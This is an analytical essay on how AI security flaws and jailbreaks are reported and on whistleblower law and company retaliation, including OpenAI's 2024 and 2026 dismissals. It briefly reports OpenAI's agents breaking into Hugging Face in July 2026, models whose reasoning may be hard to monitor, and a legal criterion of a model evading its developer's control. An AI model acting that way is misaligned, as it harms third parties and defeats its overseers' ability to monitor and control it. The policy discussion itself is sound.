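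Anthropic's two jailbreak programs have opposite rules on secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this to government pressure after the Fable 5 suspension rather than to the size of the risk. The case for secrecy is better in biology, where a published method could help someone make a weapon that no software update could protect people from. That justifies withholding the method, but not permanently banning researchers from saying that a flaw existed and how long the company took to fix it.

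### Passing one flaw to several companies

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so the finder may have to report it several times. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, proposed fixing this with standard flaw reports, a safe harbor for the people who file them, and shared coordination to get each report to everyone affected.

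Longpre and colleagues released FLARE-AI, a working version of the first and third parts, in 2026. They began by comparing 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, only three allowed anonymous reports, and many researchers did not know the companies' channels existed. They also found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors.

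The FLARE-AI form has six required fields. Researchers first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to submit as evidence. Their answers determine the remaining questions. They can then download the report or send it in one step to the developers, government agencies and flaw databases they choose, in a format that the recipients' software can read.

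FLARE-AI stores no reports centrally, but sending a report to many recipients makes a leak more likely. If each of ten recipients has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is almost 10 percent. Someone who finds a way to copy one company's weights should therefore send the report only to that company, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if the company doesn't answer. Longpre and colleagues have tested the FLARE-AI form with researchers but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. The form also cannot provide the safe harbor, which has to come from companies or lawmakers.

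Frontier companies can also share flaws with each other. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement to exchange information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into a model, and dangerous capabilities (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*). One member can share a jailbreak through a confidential channel, and the others can try it on their own models. The Forum designed the rules to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell each other.

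The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 its members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and safety procedures. The Forum also used the material to build test data and guidance on biological and cyber risks. It gave no count of the flaws shared or repaired, so outsiders can't judge how much the agreement achieves.

Sharing is voluntary, and companies outside the Forum do not automatically receive a warning. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier companies first. Non-members include Chinese developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, and they could not recall a model that people have already downloaded. Independent researchers are not members either. They can report a flaw to one member, but that member decides whether to tell the others. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks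 and protections to encourage sharing.

### Bad reports and early publication

Companies have good reasons to limit which reports they accept. On October 1, 2026, Google stopped taking reports of product flaws through its open-source bug bounty because automated submissions were increasing and the vast majority of them were invalid (Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It promised an update in early 2027 and pointed researchers to its other programs. Google had warned in March about AI-generated reports that described imaginary bugs, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

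If 5 percent of reports are valid and each report takes half an hour to check, a company spends ten hours of skilled work for every real flaw it finds. Checking the 19 false reports also delays the response to the real one. Closing the reporting program saves that time but turns away researchers with real findings.

A company could instead ask for proof that is quick to check. For flaws that expose model weights, it could put a random code in a dummy file like the one the engineer's lawyers asked for. A researcher who sends the code has shown that the flaw is real, and a chatbot cannot invent the right code. The company should promise a safe harbor to anyone who goes no further than retrieving the code. This kind of proof doesn't work for jailbreaks, where a reviewer has to judge the model's answers.

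Companies also worry that researchers will publish flaws before they are fixed. In November 2026, the security firm Alt Security said it had privately reported dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard introduced by Anthropic for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Many were still unfixed, while the five it had identified publicly all had fixes (Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*). Those five may have been fixed before they were publicized, since researchers usually publish after a repair. Publishing details of the unfixed flaws would have given attackers dozens of ways into the software.

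Shorter deadlines increase this danger for small teams, since a volunteer who maintains a program alone may not be able to fix a bug in 30 days. Anthropic says it tries to send reports no faster than maintainers can handle them, have a person review each one, and suggest fixes where it can. If others who search for bugs with AI did the same, it would also solve much of Google's problem.

### Changes since 2025

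Researchers now have more places to report AI flaws and can earn more by reporting them. In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic and OpenAI now run such programs year-round, at least for biology, and OpenAI also pays for reports of several kinds of attack on AI agents.

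Some secrecy rules have loosened. Anthropic's cyber program accepts jailbreak reports without an NDA. In May 2026 the company also changed the terms of Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos model to search for software flaws. Partners had to keep their findings inside the program, but may now share them with regulators, software maintainers and the public if they disclose responsibly (Quartz (2026)).

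The balance of power between company and researcher has changed much less. In most programs, the company still decides what counts as a flaw, how serious it is and when the researcher may speak. None of the main programs lets researchers appeal to an independent party. Outsiders who test jailbreaks without an invitation have little more legal certainty than before. Companies could begin by publishing how many valid reports they receive and how long they take to fix the flaws, without revealing any method of attack.

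## Checking which reports the law protects

Almost everywhere in the United States, an employer may fire someone for any reason that no law forbids. An employee who reports a security flaw therefore needs a statute that covers her, what she reports, and whom she tells, and that gives her a useful remedy if the company punishes her. A report covered by such a statute is a protected disclosure. A company's promise not to retaliate is a weak substitute because, as AIWI points out, internal policies usually create no enforceable rights and standard employment contracts preserve management's freedom to fire people.

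No federal whistleblower law is specific to AI. The existing ones protect government employees and people in certain industries, such as aviation, nuclear power and mining. An AI engineer has to rely on state law, on securities law or, in Europe, on the EU Whistleblower Directive. These were the main laws in force in December 2026:

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | Who may receive the report |
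|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | Suspected violations of law | Managers, colleagues who can investigate, government agencies |
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for certain AI risks | Catastrophic dangers, violations of SB 53 | Managers, some colleagues, the state attorney general, federal authorities |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Suspected violations of law, dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors, public bodies |
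| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff of listed companies and their contractors | Suspected fraud and breaches of securities rules | Supervisors, federal agencies, Congress |
| Dodd-Frank Act | People who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, contractors, shareholders, applicants | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act | Internal channels, authorities, sometimes the public |

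### Which workers have protection

California's general whistleblower statute covers employees in every industry but not contractors. AI companies often hire contractors to attack and evaluate their models, according to LawAI's legal commentary *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court that she counts as an employee, but the court would rule only after she had lost the work.

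SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, adds protection for reports of catastrophic danger. It applies only to companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. LawAI could identify only two such companies from public information that January, OpenAI and xAI, though there are probably more by now.

Even at those companies, the extra protection applies only to a "covered employee". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include unauthorized access to model weights that leads to death, injury or loss of property, so anyone who works on information security could argue that she qualifies. A company could answer that the law means only the few people who manage catastrophic risks. It could also cite the late amendments that *California AI Law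 Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports narrowed who is eligible. LawAI thinks a court may have to decide.

New York's wider definition includes former employees and individual contractors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers engineers at listed companies such as Google and Meta, but generally not those at private companies.

Narrow definitions can make a law ineffective. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley. Many of these complaints came from employees of a listed company's private subsidiary. Congress later amended the law to cover subsidiaries.

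### When a dangerous flaw breaks no law

The largest gap is that most of these laws protect only reports of a suspected violation, and no federal statute sets a general security standard for model weights. A company can therefore let every employee copy its best model without breaking federal law. Forty-four states bar dismissals that violate public policy, but courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific statute that the employer violated (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025, *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*).

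*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to get around, misrepresents the test results in public and releases the model. Bullock and Arnold doubt that this conduct is clearly illegal, or that an employee who reported it to a government agency in confidence could sue if the company fired her.

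California has since closed part of the gap with SB 53, which requires a large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. The framework has to explain how the company secures unreleased model weights. If the company promises there that only approved staff can read the weights, a server open to everyone violates state law, and any employee can report it under section 1102.5, but the same server may violate nothing if the company promises only "appropriate controls". An engineer should therefore read the framework before she writes her report and quote the commitment she thinks the company has broken. Unfortunately, the requirement to comply also gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague.

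Without a violation, she has to show a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition does mention the storage of a model, which helps. But the model itself must do one of three things:

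- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Stealing the weights doesn't meet the third condition, because the model has not evaded anyone. Directing the stolen model in an attack on hospitals doesn't meet the second. The engineer would have to argue that someone will steal the weights, remove the safeguards and build a weapon with the model's help. If she estimates a 20 percent chance of theft, a 5 percent chance that the thief or a buyer then tries to build a weapon, and a 10 percent chance that the weapon kills more than 50 people, the combined probability is 0.1 percent. That is an alarming chance of a mass killing, but nobody knows whether a judge would call it material.

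The financial harm from a theft helps her even less, since Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.2* shows that a fall in the value of a company's equity does not count as property damage. She has a much stronger claim to protection if someone has already taken the weights, because stealing trade secrets is a crime and a California appeals court held in 2013 that section 1102.5 protects reports about a coworker's illegal acts.

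Securities law applies only if the company has misled investors, for example by telling them that a handful of people can reach the weights when it knows thousands can. Even then, the legal theory is uncertain. The SEC sued the software company SolarWinds in 2023 over the company's statements about its security, but a judge dismissed most of the case and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

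New York law protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. The statute sets no minimum number of deaths, and LawAI reads it as covering a serious risk to a single person. Because it does not mention national security, an engineer in a company's New York office would have to explain how stolen model weights endanger the public. From January 2027, she can also report violations of the state's RAISE Act.

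In the EU the gap is smaller because the AI Act's cybersecurity rules for the most capable general-purpose models can make weak security itself illegal. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2026, the Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including likely future breaches and conduct that defeats the purpose of its rules. An engineer in Dublin who finds the open server therefore has a stronger claim to protection than her colleague in San Francisco.

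### Who may receive the report

California protects employees who report a violation to a manager. The state's supreme court held in 2023 that a report is protected even when the recipient already knows about the violation. The ruling helps someone who complains about a flaw that has been in the security team's files for months.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. A covered employee may use it if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI notes that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim for retaliation under SB 53.

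The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report suspected securities violations only within their company, but the Dodd-Frank Act does not. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect a vice president who had reported suspected violations to senior management and lost his job before he contacted the SEC. An engineer whose report involves investors being misled should therefore ask a lawyer about writing to the SEC before she tells her company, or at the same time.

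Section 1102.5 protects reports to any government or law enforcement agency. For catastrophic dangers that break no law, the only public bodies SB 53 lists are the state attorney general and federal authorities, and "federal authorities" may not include members of Congress. SB 53 omits California's Office of Emergency Services, to which companies must report their own incidents. The attorney general has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken a law, so reporting there may protect the engineer's job without getting the flaw fixed.

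A report can also expose her to a lawsuit over trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who reveals a secret in a sealed court filing, or in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Like most whistleblower statutes, it does not cover reports of flaws that break no law, and the immunity does not protect her from being fired. In 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss a company's suit against an employee who had taken documents to his lawyer, because the employee had not yet proved that he met the conditions for immunity. Section 1102.5 also has an exception that lets employers act against staff who break the confidentiality of trade secrets. These limits are good reasons to describe a flaw without the technical details.

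None of the American laws in the table protects someone simply for going to the press. The EU Directive does if she first reported to an authority, directly or after an internal report, and received no appropriate response within three months, or six in some cases. She can skip reporting to an authority if she reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent, that the authority would probably do nothing, or that reporting to it would lead to retaliation.

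### What a punished employee can recover

California makes retaliation fairly easy to prove. The employee must show that her report contributed to the punishment, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. If the company punishes her within 90 days of her report, the law presumes retaliation unless the company rebuts it. Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* criticizes SB 53 for lacking a proper set of remedies. This is only partly fair, because remedies from the rest of the Labor Code also apply.

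The most useful remedy may be a temporary court order, which could let an engineer keep her job while the case continues. SB 53 (text at FindLaw) lets a judge grant one as soon as there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether the company's action will frighten other employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order.

The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for each violation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Fines for other violations of SB 53 can reach $1 million. The deterrent is the prospect of a lawsuit with damages and legal fees.

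Dodd-Frank is more generous to the people it covers. It offers double back pay, and the SEC pays rewards for tips that lead to large penalties. Bullock and Arnold report that more than $2.2 billion has been paid to 444 people since 2012, an average of about $5 million each. Nobody offers a comparable reward to an employee who reports weak security at an AI company.

Speed matters as much as money. The Labor Department took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by John Barnett, a whistleblower at the aircraft maker Boeing, according to Wilson and colleagues. Employees have much less time to file. They must submit a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint within 180 days and a New York lawsuit within two years.

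### Contracts that keep people quiet

An employee with legal protection may still say nothing because of a contract she signed. In May 2024 the press revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to accept very broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms or lose equity they had already earned. The terms would have barred them indefinitely from criticizing the company, even over facts already public. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI apologized, promised not to enforce the terms and removed them from its exit documents.

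A few weeks later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. They asked companies to provide anonymous reporting channels, give up non-disparagement agreements over such risks, and support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. This last request goes further than any American law in the table.

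OpenAI's withdrawal was voluntary, and Bullock and Arnold note that it left other companies free to write similar contracts. In California, SB 53 has since prohibited frontier developers from entering into contracts that prevent covered employees from making reports protected by SB 53 or section 1102.5.

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 goes further because it forbids any action that impedes someone from telling the SEC about a possible violation, even if nobody was silenced. It also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined one, the energy company Monolith Resources, for separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards. In a July 2024 complaint invoking the rule, OpenAI employees alleged that staff had to waive such rewards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The complaint was still unresolved a year later.

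A contract can deter people from reporting even when no court would enforce it. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who believed that using government channels "would have breached the confidentiality agreements" with the company. The belief may well have been wrong, but an employee who holds it is unlikely to ask a lawyer. Companies could correct it by saying, in one plain sentence at the top of every confidentiality agreement, that nothing in the agreement limits reports to the government.

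### The proposed federal law

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced and that is now before Congress, would protect reports about an "AI security vulnerability". It defines this as any failure or lapse in security that could allow someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI technology "by theft or other means". An engineer who reports finding model weights on an open server would not need to identify a broken law or predict a number of deaths to be protected.

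The bill protects reports of other dangers only if the employee reasonably believes both that the danger is substantial and specific and that someone failed to "appropriately respond" to it. Gitau and colleagues object that no other federal whistleblower law has this second condition and that a company could cite any token response as a defense. The second condition doesn't apply to security vulnerabilities, so a report about weight storage would be among the best protected.

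It is less clear whether the bill covers flaws that expose research secrets. Bullock and Arnold think it does, but the bill defines the technology as an "artificial system", so a company might argue that a weakness that leaks only design notes falls outside that definition.

The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors who report to a manager, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress. A worker who suffers retaliation could get her job back, with double back pay and damages. She would complain to the Labor Department first but could go to court if it did not decide within 180 days, which should prevent a wait like Barnett's. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration.

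Gitau and colleagues support the bill but list several weaknesses. It doesn't cover violations of state AI laws, doesn't provide for temporary court orders, and has no protection for people whose visas depend on their employer. It also doesn't clearly include equity in back pay. They cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If a court counted only the cash half, double back pay for a year would roughly equal what an engineer lost that year and wouldn't cover shares due later.

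The bill has made little progress. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an unofficial tracker, showed in June 2026 no action on the bill since the Senate referred it to committee in May 2025, although 22 whistleblower and AI groups had urged the committee's chairman to support it. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment does not appear to have become law by early December. If it fails, Grassley will have to reintroduce the bill, because pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

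The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, also includes whistleblower protections, though Sayidali and colleagues still consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer bills, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, on licensing, testing and liability, but mentions no whistleblower terms.

The newer bills could still help indirectly. If Congress set binding security standards, leaving a server badly protected would violate federal law, and California's general statute would then protect an employee who reported it. The SAFE AI Act would set government safety standards, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

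Whistleblower protection is also not a top priority for many advocates of regulation. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups named binding standards, independent audits and respect for state laws as their minimum, and wrote only that whistleblower protections deserve attention. This ranking may be a mistake, since protecting employees requires no new regulator and could take effect sooner.

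### Objections to wider protection

Companies worry most about trade secrets. Wilson and colleagues reply that whistleblowers often don't need to reveal any, that they can disclose necessary ones only to the authorities, and that few are known to have exposed them. The small number of known cases is weak evidence, because a company may prefer to settle such a case quietly. But the first point is convincing for security flaws. A report that any employee can copy the weights unnoticed contains no secret that a competitor could use, though it could help a thief.

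The bill protects only a "lawful act". If a flaw breaks no law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act gives no immunity for revealing trade secrets about it, so a company could argue that such a report was unlawful and therefore unprotected. Congress could solve this by extending the immunity to confidential reports of security vulnerabilities.

National security raises a similar concern, particularly if AI companies do classified work. An employee who gives classified information to someone without clearance breaks other laws, and the bill would not protect her. Gitau and colleagues would protect some disclosures to the public but exclude classified material. Failing to report a flaw also harms national security when the flaw would let a foreign state take the weights.

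Some reports will be unfounded. For general dangers, the words "substantial and specific" exclude most speculation. The security provision sets a much lower standard, since an unlocked laptop could "potentially" allow a theft. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work might report something trivial to gain protection. The company could still dismiss her if it had clear evidence that it would have done so anyway, but it might have to pay lawyers to show this. I think Congress should accept that cost. The law would protect only reports to managers and officials, who can discard the trivial ones, and a higher standard would require engineers to judge how serious a flaw is before they know the whole system.

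The published debate is rather one-sided. Karl Koch and Abra Ganz, who campaign for stronger protection, helped write three of the analyses cited here (Wilson et al., Sayidali et al. and Gitau et al.). Bullock and Arnold found little open opposition from industry in 2025, but companies may have stronger objections that they raise only in private.

### One flaw and four recipients

Suppose an engineer in California maintains the storage servers of a large frontier developer. She finds that any ordinary account can read the weights of an unreleased model. She has no evidence that anyone has taken them, and she describes the flaw without technical details.

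| She tells | The flaw violates the company's published framework | The flaw is dangerous but breaks no law | If the federal bill became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Protected only if she is a covered employee and the danger is catastrophic | Protected |
| A regulator | Protected | Same conditions, and only for the attorney general or a federal authority | Protected |
| An outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | Unclear |
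| A journalist | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

Her manager is the natural first choice, and she should report in writing so that she can later prove what she reported and when. If the company does nothing, she can send the same text to the attorney general. The EU's AI Office would also accept a report from her, but the Directive works through the national laws of EU countries and probably could not prevent a dismissal in San Francisco.

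Reports to an outside evaluator are the hardest case. An evaluator may understand the flaw better than any official, but is neither a government agency nor the employee's superior. Contact with an evaluator was reportedly at issue when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. Such cases will become more common because the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Under the federal bill, an employee could argue that a hired auditor works for the company and has authority to investigate. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, and California law already protects reports of violations to a government agency. Until the law is clearer, companies should state in writing that staff may speak freely to any auditor the company hires.

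The evaluator's own staff have even less protection. If one of them finds the flaw and reports it to a regulator, neither SB 53 nor the federal bill clearly stops the developer from ending the evaluator's access in response. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to cover anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

If she goes to a journalist, the company can fire her and may sue her for breach of contract, even if everything she says is true. Her colleague in Dublin could go to the press with legal protection if the authorities had failed to act on his report in time, but she has no such right, no matter how long the server stays open.

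## Preventing security measures from being used against people who report

Someone preparing to report a security flaw can look much like someone preparing a theft. Suppose an engineer suspects that a server exposes the model weights. She opens the settings of a system she doesn't maintain, searches old tickets about it, saves copies of her warnings and messages a friend at a safety nonprofit. She may also complain in meetings. Software that scores unusual behavior would raise her score at every step. Because all these actions have the same cause, five alerts about her are hardly stronger evidence of theft than one.

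| What the security team sees | A thief's reason | A reporter's reason | What helps to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens files outside their own project | Looking for secrets | Checking how far a flaw reaches | Whether they opened the settings or the secrets themselves |
| Copies documents | Selling or using them | Proving that they warned the company | How much they copied and where it went |
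| Talks privately with outsiders | Dealing with a recruiter or competitor | Getting advice from a lawyer or an expert | Whether their job or the law allows the contact |
| Complains openly | Resentment | Nobody has fixed the flaw | Whether the complaint is accurate |

A company can easily disguise retaliation as routine enforcement of its security rules. Most people break some rule on handling information each year, for example by discussing work on a personal phone, so an investigator who searches one person's records for long enough will probably find a violation. An integrity test gives a hostile manager the same opportunity. If an engineer who has reported a security problem fails to report a staged consulting offer within two days, the company can dismiss her for a lapse that earns her colleagues a reminder. The dismissal would be retaliation even though the stated reason was true. An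 outsider can detect this only by comparing her treatment with that of other people who broke the same rule.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the security memo

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, which relied on a report in The Information. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. The dismissals followed an internal power struggle. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman.

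Aschenbrenner gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's defenses against foreign spies were badly inadequate. He showed it to colleagues and some of the leadership, and then, after a serious security incident a few weeks later, to some board members. Human resources gave him a formal warning for going to the board. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, retells this account, including the allegation that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than just warned again.

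By his account, the leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security measures that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said that he had removed the sensitive parts first and that sharing drafts this way was normal at the time. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about preparing for artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most human work) by 2027 or 2028.

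An OpenAI spokesperson told the *New York Times* in July 2024 that the company appreciated his concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". She also rejected his description of OpenAI's security and said the company had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. In his account, the incident came after his memo, which conflicts with hers, though they may be describing different incidents.

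Aschenbrenner admits that he sent the document, so the open question is whether OpenAI would have fired someone else for sending it. To answer that, an outsider would need to read the document and know how the company treated other researchers who shared drafts. That information isn't public, and neither are the memo and any written warning.

The alleged warning is easier to judge, because directors are supposed to know about a company's weaknesses and telling them is not a leak. If OpenAI did warn an employee for telling the board, its best defense would be that he bypassed managers who were already working on the problem. That objection is only about how he raised the problem, and it is a poor reason to discourage staff from telling the board about espionage.

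### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI fired three more people who worked on safety around the start of October 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the research nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team (Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

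OpenAI says it fired the three researchers over a breach of trust. It says an investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the three had broken rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader denied that the company fires people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. OpenAI has not said publicly which messages or documents broke which rule.

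The researchers dispute the charges they have heard. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni add that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still writing the rules for it while it was under way.

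Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation that he had leaked trade secrets. He denies it. His job included persuading several companies to keep their models' reasoning readable to human monitors. According to the letter, he coordinated this work with board members and top executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

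OpenAI said it fired Wang for accessing an executive's email. The letter says she had received access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT failed to do so. The executive's messages then appeared in her inbox among her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

Later reports add a possible reason for the firings. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organization Redwood Research (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, 2026). The company suspected that model designs had leaked through the chats (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, 2026). The researchers say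 they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, and they deny being the source of a September article in The Information about a new model design that is harder to monitor.

Free Press Journal also reported that the dismissals came after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. If so, the company had good reason to worry about leaks that autumn, but the arrest is not evidence about the three researchers.

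On October 29, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives sent Altman eleven sets of questions and asked for answers by November 13. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, why OpenAI considered this grounds for dismissal, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also cited two other employees who, months before the Hugging Face breach, told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply to the questions.

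Using disappearing messages does little to show whether someone leaked. Leakers use them, but so do many people who want privacy. Some contact between Redwood and OpenAI's staff was also legitimate, because OpenAI had let Redwood examine internal records about the breach. If 60 percent of honest researchers in such a job use disappearing messages and 90 percent of leakers do, finding them raises the odds that a researcher leaked by only 50 percent. The setting also deletes messages that could have cleared the researchers. Staff who work with outside evaluators would be safer using a company-approved channel that keeps a record.

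Records that OpenAI probably still has could settle some of the dispute. IT requests and mail logs should show whether Wang asked for her access to be removed and how quickly she reported the email. If they support her account, the company dismissed someone over a mistake that she had reported herself and that its own IT department had made possible. For Korbak, the most useful record would be the instructions then in force on talking to METR. The public can't see any of these records, and it can't know what the deleted messages said, who decided on the firings, or whether people who had raised no concerns were treated more leniently for the same conduct.

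The House Democrats call the three "apparent whistleblowers", but the three say they were doing their jobs. Whistleblower policies usually overlook cases like this, because an employee who talks to an outside evaluator every day may never file a formal report. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Such a rule would help both sides. It could list the approved organizations and people, the subjects staff may discuss with them, and who decides in doubtful cases. Staff would lose some freedom to talk informally, and someone would have to answer questions quickly to keep the evaluators' work from stalling.

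OpenAI may have good reasons to say little in public, including the privacy of the people it dismissed and the risk of a lawsuit. But it could have given each of them a written explanation and let them decide whether to publish it. NPR quotes Korbak as saying the company put nothing in writing. If so, the remaining staff have to guess what they are allowed to do, and cautious people will avoid much of what is allowed.

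### Why security teams suspect reporters

A thief can pose as a whistleblower. A spy caught with stolen documents has a strong incentive to say that she was collecting evidence, and a company that stops investigating whenever somebody says this would be easy to steal from. An employee who expects to be caught could even file a report in advance. Foreign intelligence services can also exploit reporting from outside the company, for example by setting up a fake safety nonprofit that asks worried researchers for details.

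A sincere report can also do damage. It may describe an unrepaired flaw where too many people can read it, or reveal a model's design to an outside expert who needs it to judge the model's risks. The expert will remember the design afterward and may keep notes on a phone that is much less secure than the company's network. Aschenbrenner's memo was presumably a good guide to OpenAI's weaknesses, so the company had a legitimate interest in who read it.

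Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, made a broader argument in 2024, after current and former employees published their open letter on the right to warn about AI risks. He wrote that safety work depends on everyone trusting that the safety staff "will keep their confidences". He has a point, since engineers will stop inviting safety researchers to meetings if they expect the researchers to publish what they hear. Time replied that the argument depends partly on the company's leaders behaving responsibly. The argument also doesn't apply to confidential reports to a board or a regulator, because these reports don't make anything public.

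These risks justify checking what a reporter did, but not treating the report itself as suspicious. A report should never excuse theft. The law and company policy can protect the disclosure and still let the company act on anything else it can prove.

A company can also make honest reporters easier to distinguish from thieves. Many reporters copy documents because they fear that the company will deny everything later. The reporting channel could include a sealed evidence store on the company's own network, where employees could deposit documents and get dated receipts. Only the board's outside lawyer could open it. Honest reporters would then have little reason to take files home, so copying them would become stronger evidence of theft. However, the store would be a target for theft because it would hold descriptions of the company's worst weaknesses, and it would help only staff who trust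 the lawyer.

### How US intelligence agencies handle the conflict

American intelligence agencies have dealt with the same conflict for longer. They mainly distinguish lawful from unlawful disclosures by who receives the information. An analyst may tell an inspector general about abuses in a secret program, but commits a crime by telling a journalist the same classified facts. Government training on insider threats teaches this distinction. President Obama's 2011 order on insider threat programs also bars these programs from trying to deter or detect lawful whistleblowing.

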